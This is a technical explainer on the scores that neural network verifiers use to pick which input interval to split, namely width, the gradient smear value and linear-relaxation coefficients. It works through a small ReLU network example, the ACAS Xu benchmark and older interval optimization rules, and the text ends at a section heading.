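# Gradient and linear-relaxation scores as estimates of input influence in ReLU networks

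## Input boxes, output bounds and four meanings of influence

Neural network verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some set, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. A typical goal is to show that a collision-avoidance network never advises a right turn while another aircraft approaches from the right, whatever the speeds and distances. The programs that attempt these proofs, called verifiers, often have to determine which input variable matters most over its range of values. They rank the variables by a score that is quick to compute: the width of the variable's interval, that width times a bound on the gradient (the smear value), or that width times a coefficient from a linear bound on the network.

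All three scores estimate an input's influence on the output by multiplying a slope by a width. This product is exact for a linear function. ReLU networks are only piecewise linear, so the scores are approximations, and their accuracy depends on both the network and the definition of influence.

### Linear pieces and input boxes

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming values by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a nonlinear function. In a ReLU network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has slope 0 for negative z and slope 1 for positive z. A neuron is "on" when the value entering its ReLU is positive and "off" when it is negative.

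*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) defines piecewise linear networks as those that reduce to a linear function plus a constant when the state of every neuron is fixed. The input set divides into polyhedra, and the network is linear on each one. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n on/off patterns, which *Learning to Split* (2025) notes is too many to go through one by one.

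The input set is usually a box, in which each input x_i ranges over its own interval of width w_i. The verifier has to show that the output satisfies some condition everywhere in the box. Bunel and colleagues point out that extra layers at the end of the network can turn any Boolean combination of linear conditions into the condition that a single output stays positive. So it is enough to consider one function f of several inputs and how low and high it can go.

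### Interval arithmetic and its slack

Interval arithmetic is the way to bound f that takes the least computation. It does the network's calculation on intervals instead of numbers. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their difference is [a − d, b − c]. ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The final interval always contains the true output range, so the method is sound. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines a sound method as one that reports that a property holds only when it does.

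Sound bounds can still be loose. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, gives a minimal example. An input x in [0, 1] feeds two neurons, one computing 2x and the other −x, and the output is their sum. The sum equals x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic adds [0, 2] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 2], which is three times as wide. To reach the value 2, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second. This is called the dependency problem, and it arises because interval arithmetic treats the two quantities as free to vary separately when both depend on the same input. The gap between the computed bounds and the true range is called the slack. It tends to grow with depth because each layer starts from the loose intervals of the layer before.

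The same calculation gives every neuron its pre-activation bounds [l, u], an interval containing every value that can enter its ReLU over the box. A neuron is stable if l is at least 0, so that it is always on, or if u is at most 0, so that it is always off. It is unstable if l is negative and u is positive. These labels depend on the bounds as well as the network, since a loose bound can make a neuron look unstable when it never switches.

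When every neuron is stable, the network is linear across the whole box, and slope times width is exact. Interval arithmetic can still produce slack, but a method that carries linear expressions in the inputs from layer to layer, such as ReluVal's symbolic intervals, does not.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Call it N:

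f(x, y) = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y)

In the example, x is the distance to an intruding aircraft, y is its angle of approach, and f is a steering angle that must not exceed 20.

Box A, taken from the paper, is x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. The pre-activation bounds are [11, 27] and [5, 11], so both neurons are always on and f is x + 2y. Its true range is [6, 16]. Interval arithmetic gives [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the property, even though the property holds comfortably.

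Box B is an addition to their example. It keeps x in [4, 6] but lets y run over [−5, 1]. Now the pre-activation bounds are [−7, 15] and [−1, 7], and both neurons are unstable. Three linear pieces meet the box:

| Where in box B | First neuron | Second neuron | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| y above −2x/3 | on | on | x + 2y |
| y between −x and −2x/3 | off | on | −x − y |
| y below −x | off | off | 0 |

The true range is [−2, 8], with the minimum at x = 6, y = −4 and the maximum at x = 6, y = 1. Interval arithmetic gives [−7, 15].

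### Branch and bound on inputs

A verifier whose bounds are inconclusive can cut the box in two and try again on each half. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the general loop. The verifier takes a subproblem from a list and computes bounds for it. If the bounds settle the property there, the verifier drops the subproblem. If it finds a counterexample, the property as a whole is false. Otherwise, it splits the subproblem and adds the parts to the list.

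On box A, one cut completes the proof if it halves the interval of y. The output bounds on the two halves are then [2, 16] and [6, 20], which together give [2, 20]. Halving the interval of x instead gives [1, 20] and [2, 21]. The upper bound on the second half still exceeds 20, so the verifier has to keep cutting.

Wang and colleagues prove that dividing every input's interval into m equal pieces shrinks the excess width of the interval bounds at least in proportion to 1/m, so enough cutting makes the bounds as tight as desired. But m pieces for each of d inputs make m^d boxes. With five inputs, halving every interval once gives 32 boxes, and doing it four times gives more than a million. For an image with hundreds of pixels, the method is impractical. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) cites this exponential growth as the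 reason many later verifiers split on neurons instead, treating the on and off cases of an unstable ReLU separately.

Input cuts are still a good option when a network has few inputs. A cut changes only two endpoints, and tighter input intervals allow tighter bounds at every layer, whereas fixing one ReLU may not tighten the bounds at earlier layers, as Bunel and colleagues observe. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the verifier PyRAT say that it still cuts inputs on smaller networks.

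Cutting the wrong input leaves two boxes about as hard as the original, and each further level of cutting can double the number of boxes. Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal's gradient-based choice with cutting the inputs in a fixed order. The gradient-based choice reduced the average depth of the search tree by only about 11%, but it reduced the running time by up to 96%. That is a 25-fold reduction, equivalent to removing between four and five levels from a full binary tree.

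Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, found a smaller but still large effect on 180 tasks. Their verifier took about 53 seconds in total with their own rule for choosing inputs and 346 seconds without it. A verifier could instead try every cut and keep the best, but that requires two bound computations per input at every step. A scoring formula is appealing because it requires none.

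### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Both of those measurements come from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles describing the relative headings, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The lowest score determines the advisory. A property combines an input box with a condition on the scores, for instance that the first score stays under a given limit.

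A network with 300 ReLUs can have at most 2^300 activation patterns, or about 10^90, but finding a violation can require checking far fewer. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports a search that moves from one linear piece to the next. For two of the properties, it identified the violating networks on the first piece it examined, and for a third it caught most of them within 10,000 pieces. Proving that there is no violation is harder because the proof has to cover the whole input box.

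The ACAS Xu benchmark is still in use. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days. ACAS Xu is well suited to input cutting because it has only five inputs. This also makes it an easy test of a ranking, since a random choice picks the best input one time in five.

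### Four things "influence" can mean

Suppose someone asks which of N's two inputs has more influence on the output. At least four different quantities could serve as the answer.

The simplest is the local gradient, the derivative of f at a single point p, usually the centre of the box:

g_i = ∂f/∂x_i at p

The gradient at p measures how fast the output changes when input i moves slightly away from its value at p. It does not depend on the interval's width, and in a ReLU network it describes only the linear piece that contains p.

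The one-at-a-time range does take the interval into account. Hold the other inputs fixed, let x_i cross its whole interval, and record the highest and lowest output. Then choose the setting of the others that makes the difference largest:

R_i = max over the other inputs of (max over x_i of f − min over x_i of f)

This is probably closest to what people mean when they say that an input matters over a range. It depends on the network and the box, not on how a verifier computes its bounds.

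A third candidate takes the steepest slope anywhere in the box and multiplies it by the width:

S_i = w_i × max over the box of |∂f/∂x_i|

S_i is an upper bound on the one-at-a-time range R_i, because the output cannot change by more than the steepest slope times the full width of the input's interval. The two are equal only if, for some setting of the other inputs, the output keeps that slope, with the same sign, across the whole interval. The true maximum slope is hard to find in a large network, so in practice verifiers work with a bound on it.

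The last quantity, the split gain, concerns the verifier's bounds. Let L and U be the computed bounds on the box, and L1, U1 and L2, U2 the bounds on the two halves after a cut on input i:

G_i = (U − L) − (max(U1, U2) − min(L1, L2))

This measures how much splitting the input's range would tighten the output bounds, which is what matters when a verifier splits an input. The value can be negative. Kern and colleagues note that some methods choose a different approximation for a neuron when its bounds change, and may produce looser output bounds on a smaller box unless the verifier keeps the old bounds.

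For N the values are as follows, with interval arithmetic as the bounding method.

| Quantity | Box A, x | Box A, y | Box B, x | Box B, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient at the centre | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One-at-a-time range | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Worst-case slope times width | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Split gain | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The second and third rows agree on box A, as they must for a linear function, but differ for y on box B. With x at 6, raising y from −5 to 1 first lowers the output from −1 to −2 and then raises it to 8, so the steepest slope of 2 applies to only five of the six units.

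The split gain for an input can differ from how much that input can change the output. On box B, splitting x gains nothing, because the half with x in [5, 6] has the same output bounds as the whole box. On box A, symbolic intervals already give exact bounds for N, so the gain is zero for both inputs, although y can still change the output by 8. An input with no influence can also have a positive gain. The function x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic on [0, 1] returns [−1, 1], and halving the input interval halves the width of those bounds.

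The gain from a cut can also be measured in more than one way. Cutting x on box B leaves the combined bounds unchanged, but the bounds on the half with x in [4, 5] shrink to [−6, 13]. If the property were that f stays below 14, that half would need no further cutting. Bunel and colleagues' rule, BaBSB, estimates the lower bounds on the two halves for each possible cut and chooses the input for which the smaller of the two is largest. They mention using the larger bound, or the product of the two, as alternatives. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adapts the rule to choose the input that gives the best single bound, lower or upper, in either half.

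The literature tends to mix these meanings. Wang and colleagues justify their score by saying that the gradient approximates an input's influence on the output, which sounds like the local gradient or the one-at-a-time range. But they compute a bound on the worst-case slope times the width, and they use it to reduce over-approximation, which corresponds to split gain. Kern and colleagues object to this step because they consider neither the gradient nor the width a good estimate of the error an input is responsible for. On N the confusion is harmless, since all four quantities rank y above x in both boxes. The risk is greater in a network where one input has a steep slope but feeds only stable neurons, while an input with a flatter slope feeds the unstable neurons that cause the slack.

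## Width times slope, the form all three scores share

On box A, N is an affine function, which means linear plus a constant. For an affine function

f(x) = c + a_1 x_1 + … + a_d x_d

slope times width involves no approximation. The output is highest when every input with a positive coefficient sits at the top of its interval and every input with a negative coefficient sits at the bottom. It is lowest in the opposite corner of the box. Going from one corner to the other changes the output by

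|a_1| w_1 + … + |a_d| w_d

and this sum is the exact width of the output range. Each input contributes one term, and no term depends on where the other inputs are.

The slope is a_i at every point, so the one-at-a-time range, the worst-case slope times the width, and the size of the local gradient times the width all equal |a_i| w_i. Only the gradient without the width can still rank the inputs wrongly. If f = x + 2y with x in [0, 10] and y in [0, 1], the gradient is larger for y, but x can change the output by 10 and y by only 2.

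On box A, f is x + 2y, where x has width 2 and y has width 4. The products of width and slope are 2 and 8, and their sum is 10, the width of the true range [6, 16].

Halving the interval of x_i halves its term, so the output width on each part falls by |a_i| w_i / 2. Cutting y on box A leaves parts with ranges [6, 12] and [10, 16], each 6 wide. Cutting x leaves [6, 15] and [7, 16], each 9 wide. The split gain is still zero in both cases, but cutting the input with the largest term narrows the range on each part the most.

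The looser bounds from interval arithmetic follow the same formula on box A, but with different coefficients. Interval arithmetic adds the widths of the two neurons without accounting for the cancellation between them, so the coefficient is 2 + 1 = 3 for x and 3 + 1 = 4 for y. The sum is 3 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 22, the width of the computed interval [0, 22]. y still scores higher than x, by 16 to 6 instead of 8 to 2. In a larger network, the two sets of coefficients could rank the inputs differently.

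When a box contains unstable neurons, there may be no single a_i for the whole box. The three scores still multiply each input's width by a number, but in place of |a_i| one uses a gradient bound, another uses a relaxation coefficient, and the third, which ranks by width alone, uses 1 for every input.

### Ranking by width alone

The widest-interval rule cuts the input with the largest w_i. It gives the same ranking as the affine formula if all the slopes are equal. Csendes (2007), in *Interval Analysis*, describes it as the traditional approach and considers it usually the best when a program can compute bounds on the function but not on its derivatives.

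The weakness of the widest-interval rule is that width depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose x in N is a distance in kilometres, and we change the unit to 100 metres. The interval [4, 6] becomes [40, 60], and we divide the weights on x by ten to compensate. The network computes the same function, and the term for x is still 0.1 × 20 = 2. But x is now 20 wide and y is 4 wide, so the rule switches from y, the better cut, to x. Normalizing the inputs before training removes the arbitrary units, but it does not make the slopes equal.

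The rule takes almost no computation, since the program already has the widths. It also cuts every input eventually, because an input that it skips keeps its width while the others shrink, until that input is the widest. All the widths therefore go to zero, and for a ReLU network the interval bounds converge on the true values.

Cutting the inputs in a fixed rotation has the same two advantages, but it performed poorly in tests with the equation solver SONIC. The thesis *Adaptive use of extended systems for the efficient verified solution* reports that rotation increased the running time and the number of boxes by factors of up to 70, compared with a rule that switches between width and derivative-based scores.

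### Where the smear value comes from

The smear value predates neural network verification by decades. It comes from programs that find every solution of a system of equations f_1(x) = 0, …, f_n(x) = 0 inside a box. These programs also use branch and bound, and they can discard a box if their bounds on some f_j exclude zero.

Kearfott and Novoa (1990), in *INTBIS, a Portable Interval Newton/Bisection Package*, introduced a way to choose which input to cut. Their program computes an interval for every partial derivative and cuts roughly the input along which the values of the equations change most rapidly. They remark that this choice implicitly scales the inputs. Changing an input's unit multiplies its width and divides the derivative by the same factor, so the product stays the same.

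Kearfott (1997), in *Empirical Evaluation of Innovations in Interval Branch and Bound Algorithms*, uses the name "maximal smear" for the scheme. With G_ji for the interval that contains the slope of f_j with respect to x_i, and |G_ji| for the largest absolute value in that interval, the score is

s_i = max over j of |G_ji| w_i

Kearfott adds that it works better than cutting the widest input without rescaling.

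The justification is the affine formula again, with intervals in place of the coefficients. Take a single differentiable function f and let m be the centre of the box. By the mean value theorem,

f(x) = f(m) + g_1 (x_1 − m_1) + … + g_d (x_d − m_d)

where each g_i lies in the interval gradient G_i. The difference x_i − m_i ranges over [−w_i/2, w_i/2], so term i lies between −|G_i| w_i / 2 and |G_i| w_i / 2. Adding the terms gives bounds on f whose total width is

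|G_1| w_1 + … + |G_d| w_d

*A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (Xu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) lists this construction, the mean value extension, among the common ways to bound a function over a box. The smear rule splits the box along the input with the largest term in the sum.

The sum equals the true width for an affine function, but is only an upper bound for any other function, because the steepest slopes need not all occur at the same point or hold across the whole interval. The score also doesn't account for how a cut on x_i can narrow the interval gradients of the other inputs, which may tighten the bounds more than halving the x_i term does.

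### The width of a product and the product of widths

Global optimization programs face the same choice of cut. They look for the guaranteed minimum of f over a box, and they discard any part whose lower bound exceeds a value that f is known to reach. Ratz and Csendes (1995), in *On the Selection of Subdivision Directions in Interval Branch-and-Bound Methods*, compared four rules for this setting. One is the widest-interval rule. Two others use the interval gradient:

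Hansen and Walster: w(G_i) × w_i

Ratz: w(G_i × (X_i − m_i)) = |G_i| w_i

Here X_i is the interval of x_i, and w( ) is the width of an interval. The fourth rule uses w_i if X_i contains zero, and otherwise divides w_i by the smallest absolute value in X_i. The rule is meant to account for the spacing of floating-point numbers.

Hansen and Walster wanted to estimate how far f moves as x_i crosses its interval with the other inputs fixed at their midpoints, which is the one-at-a-time range for one setting of those inputs. They multiply the widths of two intervals, while Ratz multiplies the intervals and then takes the width of the product. For a single function, Ratz's result is the smear value.

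The two formulas agree only when one end of the interval gradient is zero. If the slope can be positive or negative, the product of widths is larger, by up to a factor of two. If the slope has a fixed sign, the product of widths is smaller, and for a constant slope it is zero. On box A, where the slopes of N are exactly 1 and 2, Hansen and Walster's formula gives both inputs a score of zero even though y can move the output by 8, so it is a poor measure of influence. It makes more sense as a measure of how much the slope varies, since a method that tracks linear expressions has no slack left to remove when the slopes are constant.

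Ratz and Csendes illustrate the rules on f = x_1 × x_2 × x_3:

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | [0, 1] | [−10, 20] | [1000, 2000] |
| Interval gradient | [−20000, 40000] | [0, 2000] | [−10, 20] |
| Width | 1 | 30 | 1000 |
| Product of widths | 60000 | 60000 | 30000 |
| Width of the product (smear) | 40000 | 60000 | 20000 |

The widest-interval rule cuts x_3. Hansen and Walster's rule has a tie, which Ratz and Csendes settle in favour of the lower index, so it cuts x_1. The smear rule cuts x_2. In this example, the smear values are also the exact one-at-a-time ranges. With two of the factors fixed, f is linear in the third, so its steepest slope applies across the whole interval.

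Whichever input the program cuts, the output range of the two halves combined is still [−20000, 40000], so all three cuts are worthless by the definition of split gain. But cutting x_2 gives halves with output ranges [−20000, 10000] and [0, 40000]. If the program has already found a point where f is −10000 or less, it can discard the second half at once. After either of the other cuts, both halves have lower bounds of −10000 or less, so the program has to keep them.

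### How much the choice of rule saved

Ratz and Csendes tested the rules on 39 standard optimization problems with 2 to 30 variables, using the same branch-and-bound program each time. *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization* (Csendes and Ratz, 1997) reports a similar experiment with a different implementation and an overlapping set of problems. The table gives computing time as a percentage of the time with the widest-interval rule. Each "without" row leaves out the problem on which the widest-interval rule took longest.

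| | Hansen and Walster | Ratz (smear) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 paper, average over problems | 84% | 78% |
| 1995 paper, total time | 38% | 37% |
| 1995 paper, total without Box's function | 89% | 87% |
| 1997 paper, average over problems | 93% | 94% |
| 1997 paper, total time | 10% | 9% |
| 1997 paper, total without the problem EX2 | 85% | 88% |

In each paper, a single problem accounts for most of the 60 to 90% saving in the totals. In the 1997 experiment, that problem is EX2, a parameter estimation task with five variables. The widest-interval rule took 18,343 seconds to solve it, out of 19,027 for the whole set, while the smear rule took 1,080. On the remaining problems, both gradient-based rules saved between 11 and 15% of the total time, and for many of the easy ones the choice of rule made no difference.

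Saving time on the hardest problems is still useful, because those are the ones on which solvers run out of time. On the six problems that made up about 99% of the work in the 1997 experiment, the smear rule took on average 67% as long as the widest-interval rule. Csendes says that the advantage generally grew with difficulty. Across the full set, both gradient-based rules differed significantly from the widest-interval rule in computing time (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.037 and 0.044), but not from each other. The relative-width rule did badly in both experiments, and on one problem it took 326 times as long as the widest-interval rule.

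The smear rule was slower than the widest-interval rule on some problems. On Beale's function, it took 30% longer in the 1995 experiment and 55% longer in the 1997 one. On Box's function, which has three variables, it took 6% of the widest-interval rule's time in the earlier paper but 193% in the later one. The later version of the problem was apparently much easier, since the widest-interval rule needed 91 function evaluations for it instead of 29,989. Csendes advises anyone with a characteristic set of problems to try all the rules on it.

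These experiments measure total search time, so they do not show whether a score estimates influence well. Csendes also describes a study with Klatte and Ratz that comes closer to that question. They examined rules that try the possible cuts, then choose one by the bounds on the resulting halves. Rules that raised the lower bound of the worse half, or minimized the overlap between the two halves' bounds, were more efficient than rules that made those bounds as narrow as possible, which had commonly been assumed to be best. Bunel and colleagues later used the first criterion, raising the worse half's lower bound, in BaBSB.

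This weakens the derivation of the smear value, which concerns only width. Even so, the gradient-based rules made the same choices as the better criteria more often than the other rules did. The smear value seems to be a decent guide to good cuts, though not quite for the reason given in its derivation.

### When a rule can neglect an input

If a score leads the program to stop cutting an input permanently, the bounds may not converge. Csendes and Ratz call a rule balanced if, along any infinite sequence of ever smaller boxes that the program processes, it cuts each input of positive width infinitely many times. They prove that the widths of the boxes go to zero if and only if the rule is balanced.

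The widest-interval rule is balanced, as argued earlier, but the smear rule need not be. Csendes and Ratz give the example f = x_1² × x_2⁴ on the unit square. On a box where x_1 spans [0, 1] and x_2 spans [0, d], the smear values are 2d⁴ and 4d⁴, so the rule cuts only x_2. This does no harm, because the boxes shrink toward the line x_2 = 0, where f has its minimum of 0 for every x_1.

Csendes and Ratz prove that their algorithm can stop cutting an input x_i only if f no longer depends on x_i in the limit. Suppose the rule stops cutting x_i. The width of x_i then stays fixed, while the scores of the inputs that the algorithm keeps cutting fall to zero along with their widths. Since x_i never has the top score again, its score must also fall to zero. Its width is fixed, so the bound on its slope must fall to zero, which means that f does not depend on x_i in the limit. Csendes and Ratz assume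 a continuously differentiable function, but this argument needs only slope bounds that stay finite and do not grow as the box shrinks, so it also works for ReLU networks.

Hansen and Walster's rule can leave an input uncut even when it affects f. For f = x_1 + x_2², the slope in x_1 is always 1, so its range has zero width. The product of widths is therefore zero, and the rule never cuts x_1. The optimization program handles this by also discarding any box on which f only rises or only falls along some input, assuming that the minimum lies in the interior. Without that test, the bounds may never converge. A verifier cannot discard a box for that reason because its proof has to cover every point.

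The smear rule can also fail when the bounding method is crude. Suppose a program bounds f = (x − x) + y² with plain interval arithmetic. The slope in x is exactly zero, so the rule never cuts x. But the computed range of x − x is [−w_x, w_x], and this slack remains however finely the program cuts y. The widest-interval rule would eventually cut x and remove the slack.

### Several outputs at once

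Everything so far concerns a single function, but an equation solver has one function per equation, a constrained optimizer has an objective and constraints, and an ACAS Xu network has five outputs. Each input then has a smear value for each function, and the program has to combine these values into one score.

Kearfott and Novoa take the maximum over the functions, and another common choice is the sum. In *Inner Regions and Interval Linearizations for Global Optimization* (2011), Trombettoni, Araya and colleagues divide each smear value by the total of all the inputs' smear values for the same function, then add up the resulting shares over the functions.

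These can disagree even for affine functions. Let f_1 = 10x + 6y and f_2 = 6y, with both inputs in [0, 1]. The last column shows the choice after dividing f_2 by ten, which does not change where f_2 is zero.

| Combination | x | y | Input to cut | After dividing f_2 by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 6 | x | x |
| Sum | 10 | 12 | y | x |
| Sum of shares | 0.625 | 1.375 | y | y |

The maximum reflects only the function that an input affects most. The sum includes an input's effects on all the functions, but functions with large values dominate it. Multiplying by the slope removed the dependence on the units of the inputs, but the maximum and the sum depend on the units of the outputs. Using shares removes that dependence too, but gives every function equal weight whether or not it matters to the result.

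Trombettoni and colleagues tested two replacements for the sum of shares in their optimizer on 70 problems. With the maximum, nine problems took more than twice as long, including four that took more than 100 times as long. Two took less than half as long, and the other 59 fell in between. With the widest-interval rule, which ignores slopes, 29 problems took more than twice as long, but one ran about 50 times faster. In this test, using slopes mattered more often than how they were combined.

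Araya and Neveu (2016), in *lsmear*, object to weighting all constraints equally. Their method replaces the objective and every constraint with a linear approximation around the centre of the box, using the midpoints of the interval derivatives as coefficients. It then solves the resulting linear program to get a Lagrange multiplier λ_j for each constraint g_j. The multiplier measures how much the best objective value would improve if the constraint were slightly looser, and it is zero if the solution does not reach the constraint's limit. The method adds all the λ_j g_j to the objective and cuts the input with the largest smear value for the combined function. If the linear program has no solution, the method uses the plain sum instead.

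This changes the ranking in two ways. A constraint that does not limit the optimum drops out, so it adds nothing to the score of an input that affects only that constraint. The method also adds the derivatives before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects can cancel. If one constraint contains x and another −x, with equal multipliers, their contributions to the score of x sum to zero, whereas the plain sum would count x twice.

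Araya and Neveu compared the method with rotation, the widest-interval rule and the three combinations in the table on 66 constrained problems from the COCONUT benchmark. It solved more than 90% of them within twice the time the fastest rule took on the same problem. They chose problems that at least one rule could solve in 2 to 3,600 seconds, so the result is little evidence of how the method performs on very easy or very hard ones. Ten years later, Xu and colleagues still describe the best choice of input to cut as an open question.

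For a network, the cancellation may matter more than the weights. The lowest score determines the ACAS Xu advisory, so only the differences between scores matter. Suppose two scores are 5x + y and 5x − y, with both inputs in [0, 1]. Summing the smear values gives 10 for x and 2 for y. But the scores differ by 2y, so x has no effect on which is lower. A verifier would rank y first if it turned the property into a single output, as Bunel and colleagues propose, and then computed the slope of that output.

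## Gradient smear in a ReLU network

A ReLU network has no derivative at a point where one of its neurons switches on or off, and a box can contain many such points. To compute a smear value, a verifier needs an interval that covers the slope on both sides of every switch in the box. ReluVal computes this interval with a forward and a backward pass through the network.

### ReluVal's two passes

Layer by layer, the forward pass computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, both as linear expressions in the inputs. At each ReLU, it evaluates these expressions over the box to get the pre-activation bounds [l, u]. It then updates the expressions and records an interval for the ReLU's slope, which Wang and colleagues call the gradient mask.

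| Neuron | Mask | Lower expression | Upper expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | [0, 0] | becomes 0 | becomes 0 |
| Always on | [1, 1] | stays the same | stays the same |
| Unstable | [0, 1] | becomes 0 | becomes the constant u if it can go negative in the box |

The last replacement is necessary because a ReLU's output is never negative, so an expression that goes below 0 is not an upper bound on it. In the first hidden layer, a neuron's lower and upper expressions are identical, so constants always replace both if the neuron is unstable. This happens to both neurons of N on box B. ReluVal's output bounds are then [0, 15] − [0, 7] = [−7, 15], no better than interval arithmetic.

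The backward pass is ordinary backpropagation with intervals instead of numbers. It starts from the output weights and repeats two operations for each hidden layer, from last to first:

1. Multiply each neuron's interval by its mask.
2. Multiply the results by the weights leading into the layer and add them up, which gives an interval for each neuron in the layer before.

At the first layer, the second operation gives an interval gradient G_i for each input. ReluVal then halves the interval of the input with the largest smear value, |G_i| w_i.

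On box A, both masks are [1, 1], so the backward pass returns the exact slopes, 1 and 2. On box B, both masks are [0, 1]. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the calculation is

first neuron: 1 × [0, 1] = [0, 1]

second neuron: −1 × [0, 1] = [−1, 0]

G_x = 2 × [0, 1] + 1 × [−1, 0] = [−1, 2]

G_y = 3 × [0, 1] + 1 × [−1, 0] = [−1, 3]

The widths are 2 and 6, so the smear values are 2 × 2 = 4 for x and 3 × 6 = 18 for y, and ReluVal would cut y.

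The intuition for the score was that the gradient "approximates the influence" of an input. With the interval gradient, the smear value is always at least as large as the one-at-a-time range.

### Why the interval stays valid across a kink

The smear value for smooth functions was derived using the mean value theorem, which needs a derivative at every point between the two it compares. Kearfott (1996), in *Interval Extensions of Non-Smooth Functions for Global Optimization and Nonlinear Systems Solvers*, pointed out that most interval branch-and-bound methods made a similar assumption, and gave rules that work without it. For max(a, b), the slope with respect to a is 1 if the interval of a lies entirely above that of b, 0 if it lies entirely below, and [0, 1] otherwise. With b = 0, this rule is the same as the mask ReluVal used 22 years later.

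These rules require the function to be continuous. If a function may jump in the box, Kearfott's rule returns the whole real line as the slope interval, because a jump changes the value by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance. A ReLU bends at 0 but does not jump, so its slope interval stays finite.

One of Kearfott's examples, |x² − x| − 2x + 2, has a kink at the zero being sought, x = 1, where its slope changes from −3 to −1. For the interval [0.7, 1.1], Kearfott's rules give slopes of [−3, −1.3]. The program used these slopes to work out where a zero could lie, which reduced the interval to about [0.997, 1.1] in one step. After nine steps, the interval had reached the target width of one millionth.

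For a ReLU network, the validity of the interval has a short proof that involves no derivatives. Take two points p and q in the box that differ only in input i, and follow the difference between them through the network. At any neuron, let a and b be the values that enter the ReLU at p and q. Then

ReLU(b) − ReLU(a) = s (b − a)

for some number s in the neuron's mask. If the neuron is always on, s is 1, and if it is always off, s is 0. If it is unstable, s lies between 0 and 1, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, and never in the opposite direction.

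The weights carry these differences to the next layer exactly. At the output,

f(q) − f(p) = g (q_i − p_i)

where g is the result of ordinary backpropagation with the numbers s as the slopes of the ReLUs. ReluVal's backward pass does the same calculation with intervals that contain those numbers, so G_i contains g. Since q_i and p_i differ by at most w_i,

|f(q) − f(p)| ≤ |G_i| w_i

where |G_i| is again the largest absolute value in G_i. This holds for every such pair of points, including the pair that gives the one-at-a-time range R_i, so R_i is at most the smear value.

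If p and q differ in several inputs, the same argument bounds the change in output by a sum with one term per input. The smear values therefore add up to at least the width of the true output range. On box B they add up to 22, while the true range [−2, 8] has width 10.

### How far above the true influence it can be

The steepest slope that actually occurs in the box, multiplied by the width, falls between the other two quantities:

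| Box B | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time range | 2 | 10 |
| Steepest slope times width | 2 | 12 |
| Smear value | 4 | 18 |

The gap between the last two rows comes from an activation pattern that cannot occur. N would have slopes of 2 and 3 if the first neuron were on and the second were off. That requires 2x + 3y > 0 and x + y < 0, so y would have to be above −2x/3 and below −x, which is impossible for positive x. The backward pass does not rule this pattern out, because it gives each unstable neuron its own interval [0, 1], as if the neuron could switch independently of the rest. This is the dependency problem again, but it affects slopes instead of values.

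The error can double with every layer. Take a single input z in [−1, 1] and a layer with two neurons, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Their difference is z, so the layer passes its input on unchanged and the true slope is 1. But both neurons are unstable, and the backward pass gives

1 × [0, 1] + (−1) × [−1, 0] = [0, 2]

The upper end, 2, corresponds to both neurons being on, but at most one can be on at a time. A network of k such layers still computes z, but its interval gradient is [0, 2^k]. With six hidden layers, as in ACAS Xu, the smear value is 128, while the output can change by only 2. Plain interval arithmetic gives the exact output range [−1, 1] for this network at any depth. So a large smear value does not imply loose output bounds, and cutting this input would not tighten them.

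A rough calculation suggests that wide layers can be worse. Suppose each layer has 50 neurons, all unstable, and the weights have equal magnitude w and random signs. Once the gradient intervals are symmetric around zero, each step back through a layer sums 50 of them, so their size grows by a factor of 50w. At a typical point, only about half of the neurons are on and their contributions partly cancel, so the actual gradient grows by a factor of about √25 w = 5w. The bound therefore becomes about ten times looser with each layer. Trained weights are not random, and many neurons are stable in a small box, so this is closer to a worst case than a prediction for ACAS Xu. But stable neurons don't undo the loosening, because interval width introduced at later layers still adds up on the way back to the inputs.

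The intervals narrow as the verifier cuts the box and more neurons become stable, so the smear value is probably least accurate for the first few cuts. These cuts affect every box below them in the search tree.

*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) also objects that even when the bound on the slope is exact, the network may reach it only in a very small region. For example, f = ReLU(100x − 99) on [0, 1] has a slope of 100 only on the last hundredth of the interval. Its smear value is 100, although the output only moves from 0 to 1. This example involves no impossible pattern, and a better bound on the slope would not help.

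An overestimate does not harm the choice of cut if it multiplies every input's score by the same factor. On box B, the factors are 2 for x and 1.8 for y. The factors can differ because inputs may feed different unstable neurons.

### A missing absolute value

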